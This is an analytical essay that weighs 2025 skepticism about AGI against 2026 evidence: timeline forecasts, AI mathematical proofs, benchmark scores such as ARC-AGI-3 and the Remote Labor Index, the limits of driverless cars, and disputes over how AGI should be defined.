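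In the August 2026 *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) no longer relied mainly on time horizons, because nobody knows what horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite one would be enough. They preferred to extrapolate "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that uplift minus 1 doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would need an uplift of 20. At that rate, uplift minus 1 would grow from 1 to 19 in about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the automated coder in May 2028.

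The starting figure is very uncertain. Anthropic's employees estimated their own uplift at about 4, while METR found only 1.04 to 1.2 in a study and thought this was probably too low. Starting from 1.2, the same calculation gives 33 months, which puts the date in 2029. The authors acknowledged that they might have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views when they chose such numbers.

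METR's report on Anthropic then led Lifland, Halstead and colleagues to bring their dates forward sharply. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026), they forecast that an AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff would probably arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slowed development. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, a higher bar than AGI as defined here, would arrive before 2028.

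They published the new forecast within a week of METR's report and warned that it might contain modelling errors. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had implied a chance of under 4% that AI would speed up progress as much as they now believed it had. Either their model was badly wrong about feedback or METR's estimate is too high. Outsiders cannot easily tell which, because most of the evidence is redacted.

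## Where the two sides part, and what the evidence shows

Readers can check some of what Metz wrote before the forecasters' dates arrive, because much of it describes what machines could and couldn't do in 2025. Results from 2026 contradict some parts of that description but not others.

### Original ideas

In the extracts on Slashdot, Metz wrote that people can think of things "that the world has never seen", whereas machines typically repeat or enhance what they have already seen. Mathematics now has strong counterexamples. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, as OpenAI announced in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. The result also settles, in every dimension, the Kakeya conjecture about how little room a needle needs to turn around; human mathematicians had proved the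 three-dimensional case only in 2025.

In November, Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. The proof is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

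A proof that nobody had found in more than 160 years can't have been repeated from the training data. One could still call it an enhancement, since it builds on known mathematics, but so does nearly everything human mathematicians publish. Metz's word "typically" allows for exceptions, but these are large ones.

It is less clear how far this success carries over to work that a computer can't check, such as writing history or designing products. People had also chosen the problems. Proving a given statement takes new ideas, but these proofs don't test the ability to see that a statement is worth proving, which was Riemann's own contribution.

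*GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of the model it released in September 2026, compares Astra's scores with those of GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's previous leading model. The scores show that progress was uneven across fields.

| Test | Subject | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | advanced mathematics | 83.0% | 97.6% |
| Terminal-Bench Science | scientific work on a computer | 22.4% | 64.6% |
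| AutomationBench | professional work | 18.1% | 41.4% |
| MedChemBench | medicinal chemistry | 47.4% | 49.3% |
| LifeSciBench | life sciences | 59.9% | 60.3% |

Progress extended beyond mathematics, but the model that solved nearly all of the hardest tier of FrontierMath barely improved in medicinal chemistry and the life sciences. AI systems also seem to lag in writing, which no program can grade reliably. Mowshowitz, who reviews AI news every week, considers them "remarkably bad at it".

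Ben Goertzel, one of the researchers who made AGI a field of study, told Scientific American that Astra does nothing he couldn't do himself, though it works faster, and that it lacks a creative spark (Musser, *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*). This is one user's impression, and Astra has done some things that no person had. For example, it helped prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers differ by at most 186, where the best earlier bound was 240. But that proof improved a known result, which is close to what Metz meant by "enhance".

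### The breadth of human work

Metz was right that the benchmarks of May 2025 covered only a small part of what people do. Five months later, Mazeika and colleagues introduced a broader one in *Remote Labor Index*. It gives AI agents freelance projects that clients had paid for and measures how often the result is at least as good as the human professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%.

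The best score rose sixteenfold in 13 months, or about four doublings. That rate can't continue, because one more doubling would bring the score to 83% and another would pass 100%. The size of the rise also depends heavily on one model. Anthropic's comparison puts both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra at about 21%, which is still eight times the best score of a year earlier.

An average of 41.3% could describe very different systems. If an AI did 41% of the kinds of project perfectly every time and failed at the rest, clients could stop hiring people for the kinds it did well. If it had a 41% chance of succeeding at every kind, clients would have to check everything it produced, and in some trades checking takes nearly as long as doing the work.

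Freelance projects are also unusually well defined. The client has already decided what they want and written it down, and the job ends with a file that someone can inspect. Employees spend much of their time working out what needs doing, or dealing with colleagues who disagree about it. So even a perfect score would leave a good deal of human work untested, and Metz's objection would still apply, though to much less work than in 2025.

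### Unfamiliar situations

Metz wrote that machines "struggle to master the unexpected", meaning challenges that don't resemble what has happened before. A benchmark called ARC-AGI-3 comes close to testing this directly. It consists of small turn-based puzzle games with no instructions, so the player has to experiment to work out the rules and the goal of each game. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, tried the games on about 500 members of the public and found that people can solve all of them. Scores depend on how many actions a model needs compared with people, which penalises blind trial and error.

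Earlier in 2026, the leading models could hardly play the games in ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8%. Then ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported 62.7% for Astra in the standard setup and 99.9% in one that preserved its reasoning between moves.

OpenAI had already found the likely reason for such a gap when it investigated Sol's low score. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders explain that the standard setup discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol still had its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them. Once the record grew past 175,000 characters, the setup also deleted the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised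 old material instead of deleting it, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would score 48%.

Astra's results fit this explanation. In the standard setup it scored between 17.5% and 62.7%, depending on how much reasoning it was set to do, but with its reasoning preserved it scored at least 96.7% at every setting. Most of its failures in the standard setup therefore seem to come from lost memory rather than an inability to work out the games.

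People don't lose their train of thought after each move, so the 99.9% score is the fairer comparison with human players. ARC Prize, however, believes that a future AGI should also be able to succeed in the standard setup, by deciding for itself what to write down. Independent researchers paraphrased in Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* warned that Astra's record scores relied on heavy prompt optimisation. That objection is weak here, because the two settings are general and OpenAI also uses them in its own products.

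At its highest effort setting, with its reasoning preserved, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had predicted before the launch that people would remain more efficient than machines in this way, and it acknowledges that Astra has reached the human level. This is strong evidence against Metz's claim as he put it. But the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize points out that they don't represent the open-endedness of the real world. Metz had the same difference in mind between Go and ordinary life.

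Driverless cars have to cope with the real world, and their record is mixed. In November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several drove into a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Fortune reported the ban in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, along with Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, in which its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

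The two findings are compatible. Crash rates mostly reflect ordinary driving, in which constant attention and quick reactions prevent many accidents. A closed freeway is unusual, but most drivers understand at once what a patrol car blocking the road means. Cars running the same software can also repeat a mistake, which may be why several entered the closure. Waymo's system is specialised and shows little about what language models can do, but the episode supports Metz's more modest point that good average performance can hide trouble with rare events.

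### Whether the gains needed a new idea

Metz reported that Frosst and other sceptics thought human-level AI would require at least one big idea that nobody had thought of yet. The results of 2026 do not appear to rest on such an idea. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that today's varied methods are mostly ways of harnessing the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. His description of the technology is close to Frosst's, but the two disagree about how far it can go.

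Pachocki also published how well 13 OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 onwards, predicted a sample of the company's own code. The measure is the average of the pretraining penalty, known as the loss. For METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that it fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Perplexity is another way of expressing the same quantity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. If the loss uses natural logarithms, as is usual, then

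perplexity = e^loss

and the two rates correspond to cutting perplexity by about 2% and 14% a year.

GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 came out almost three years apart but differed little in loss, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. He concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from later training and the shift to reasoning models. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but overall capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of that difference came from reinforcement learning. Loss doesn't reflect that kind of gain because it measures a model before reinforcement learning begins, as Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

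According to a forum post by gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, OpenAI largely failed to scale up its pretraining during the two flat years. If so, those years don't show what successful scaling would have achieved, and they don't vindicate the sceptics who said in 2025 that scaling up pretraining had stopped bringing improvements. The post also offers an ordinary explanation for the sudden improvement in 2026, which is that OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years of accumulated research at once and used computing power it already had. gw treats this as the default explanation, not as established fact. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve may be an artefact of the measurement, and OpenAI admits that its sample of code was small.

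Research can accumulate without containing a big idea. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using different combinations of the published methods and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the computing power needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and better model designs and training methods cut it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they cut it by a factor of about 44. Most of the gain came from collecting more text and filtering it better. The balance may be different in large models, which are less sensitive to poor data, and Patel and Han note that the main value of new designs was that they made much larger training runs possible.

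The doubling in speed that METR found at Anthropic is harder to explain. Davidson (2026) points out in *Updates from METR report* that the company's training compute did not start growing faster, so simple scaling is unlikely to be the cause. METR guessed that the cause was mostly AI assistance. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running forum thread by a pseudonymous blogger, proposed a simpler explanation after METR's report came out. OpenAI's models had shown a similar doubling in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's may have come from the same technique a year later. If so, the doubling was a one-time step for each company rather than the start of a feedback loop.

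Epoch AI looked for an acceleration around 2024 in four measures of AI capability and found it in three. On the fourth, models had five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent training had not focused on. This result fits the view that reinforcement learning caused much of the acceleration.

So the gains probably came from both better pretraining and reinforcement learning, though outsiders can't tell how much each contributed. Researchers already knew of both in May 2025. Companies keep many of their methods secret, and an unpublished invention may have contributed, but nothing in the public record shows that one was needed.

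None of this proves that the same methods will reach AGI. But Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, argued in 2026 that the sceptics' conclusion wouldn't follow even if AGI did need a new idea. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, an essay on his blog Astral Codex Ten, he says the key question is how much of a new paradigm AGI needs. He lists the landmarks on the way to today's models, including the multi-layer perceptron (an early layered neural network) in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer in 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022 and reasoning models in 2024.

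The gaps between those dates are 43, seven, five and two years. A missing idea on the scale of the reasoning models might therefore take only a couple of years to appear, but if it is as fundamental as deep learning was, the history suggests decades. The shrinking gaps are weaker evidence of a short wait than they seem, because the later items are smaller steps than the earlier ones, and a list drawn up in 2046 might leave some of them out.

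Continual learning is the most popular candidate, but people disagree about how big an idea it would take. Commenters on Astral Codex Ten argued over whether it needs a new kind of model. One thought companies had little reason to pursue it while they were replacing their models every few months. If so, the obstacle is more a matter of economics than of discovery, but this is a guess.

### Whether AGI has already arrived

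Metz wrote that identifying AGI is "essentially a matter of opinion", and events in September 2026 supported this view. When OpenAI released Astra, the company's president, Greg Brockman, called it the beginning of "the AGI era" and added, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, said that "AGI has arrived". A week after the release, the AGI Society, an organisation of researchers in the field, noted in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither man had given a definition or a test.

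The society compared Astra with tests that researchers had proposed over several decades, and concluded that no generally accepted test for AGI exists. It also warned against adding together the achievements of different systems. OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, came from a stronger internal model, and Astra only formalised and verified it. ARC Prize, whose benchmark Astra had just mastered, said it was not calling the model AGI.

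Researchers who accept that Astra is impressive still judge it by different standards. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice president, told Musser that generality and skill are separate. In his view, AGI arrived with the first large language models, because they were general even though they were barely articulate. A pocket calculator, by contrast, is superhuman but narrow. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, replied in effect that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the whole internet and would learn better than people do from much less.

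Metz was wrong under Agüera y Arcas's definition, by which AGI already existed when he wrote. Brockman's claim looks premature under OpenAI's historical definition, which is about economically valuable work. Astra matched professionals on only about a fifth of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, and Fable 5.2 did so on fewer than half.

The definition used here, matching human ability across the whole range of mental tasks, is also ambiguous, because "human ability" could mean that of one person or of people collectively. No single person could complete most of the projects in the index either, because they come from many different trades. Astra may well be ahead of an ordinary person on more tasks than it is behind, but it clearly does not yet match what people can do collectively, each in their own line of work.

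Without a test for AGI, Metz's forecast is also hard to disprove. "Any time soon" sets no date, and if AGI is a matter of opinion, he can reject any announcement that it has arrived. Altman's forecast has a date, the end of Trump's term, but OpenAI can declare it fulfilled.

Marcus answered Huang with a more definite standard, a set of ten very different tasks that he and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage had proposed in a piece about where AI would be at the end of 2027. According to the AGI Society, they had said that completing at least eight would be strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. People can object to the choice of tasks or the threshold, but Marcus and Brundage set both before anyone knew what Astra could do.
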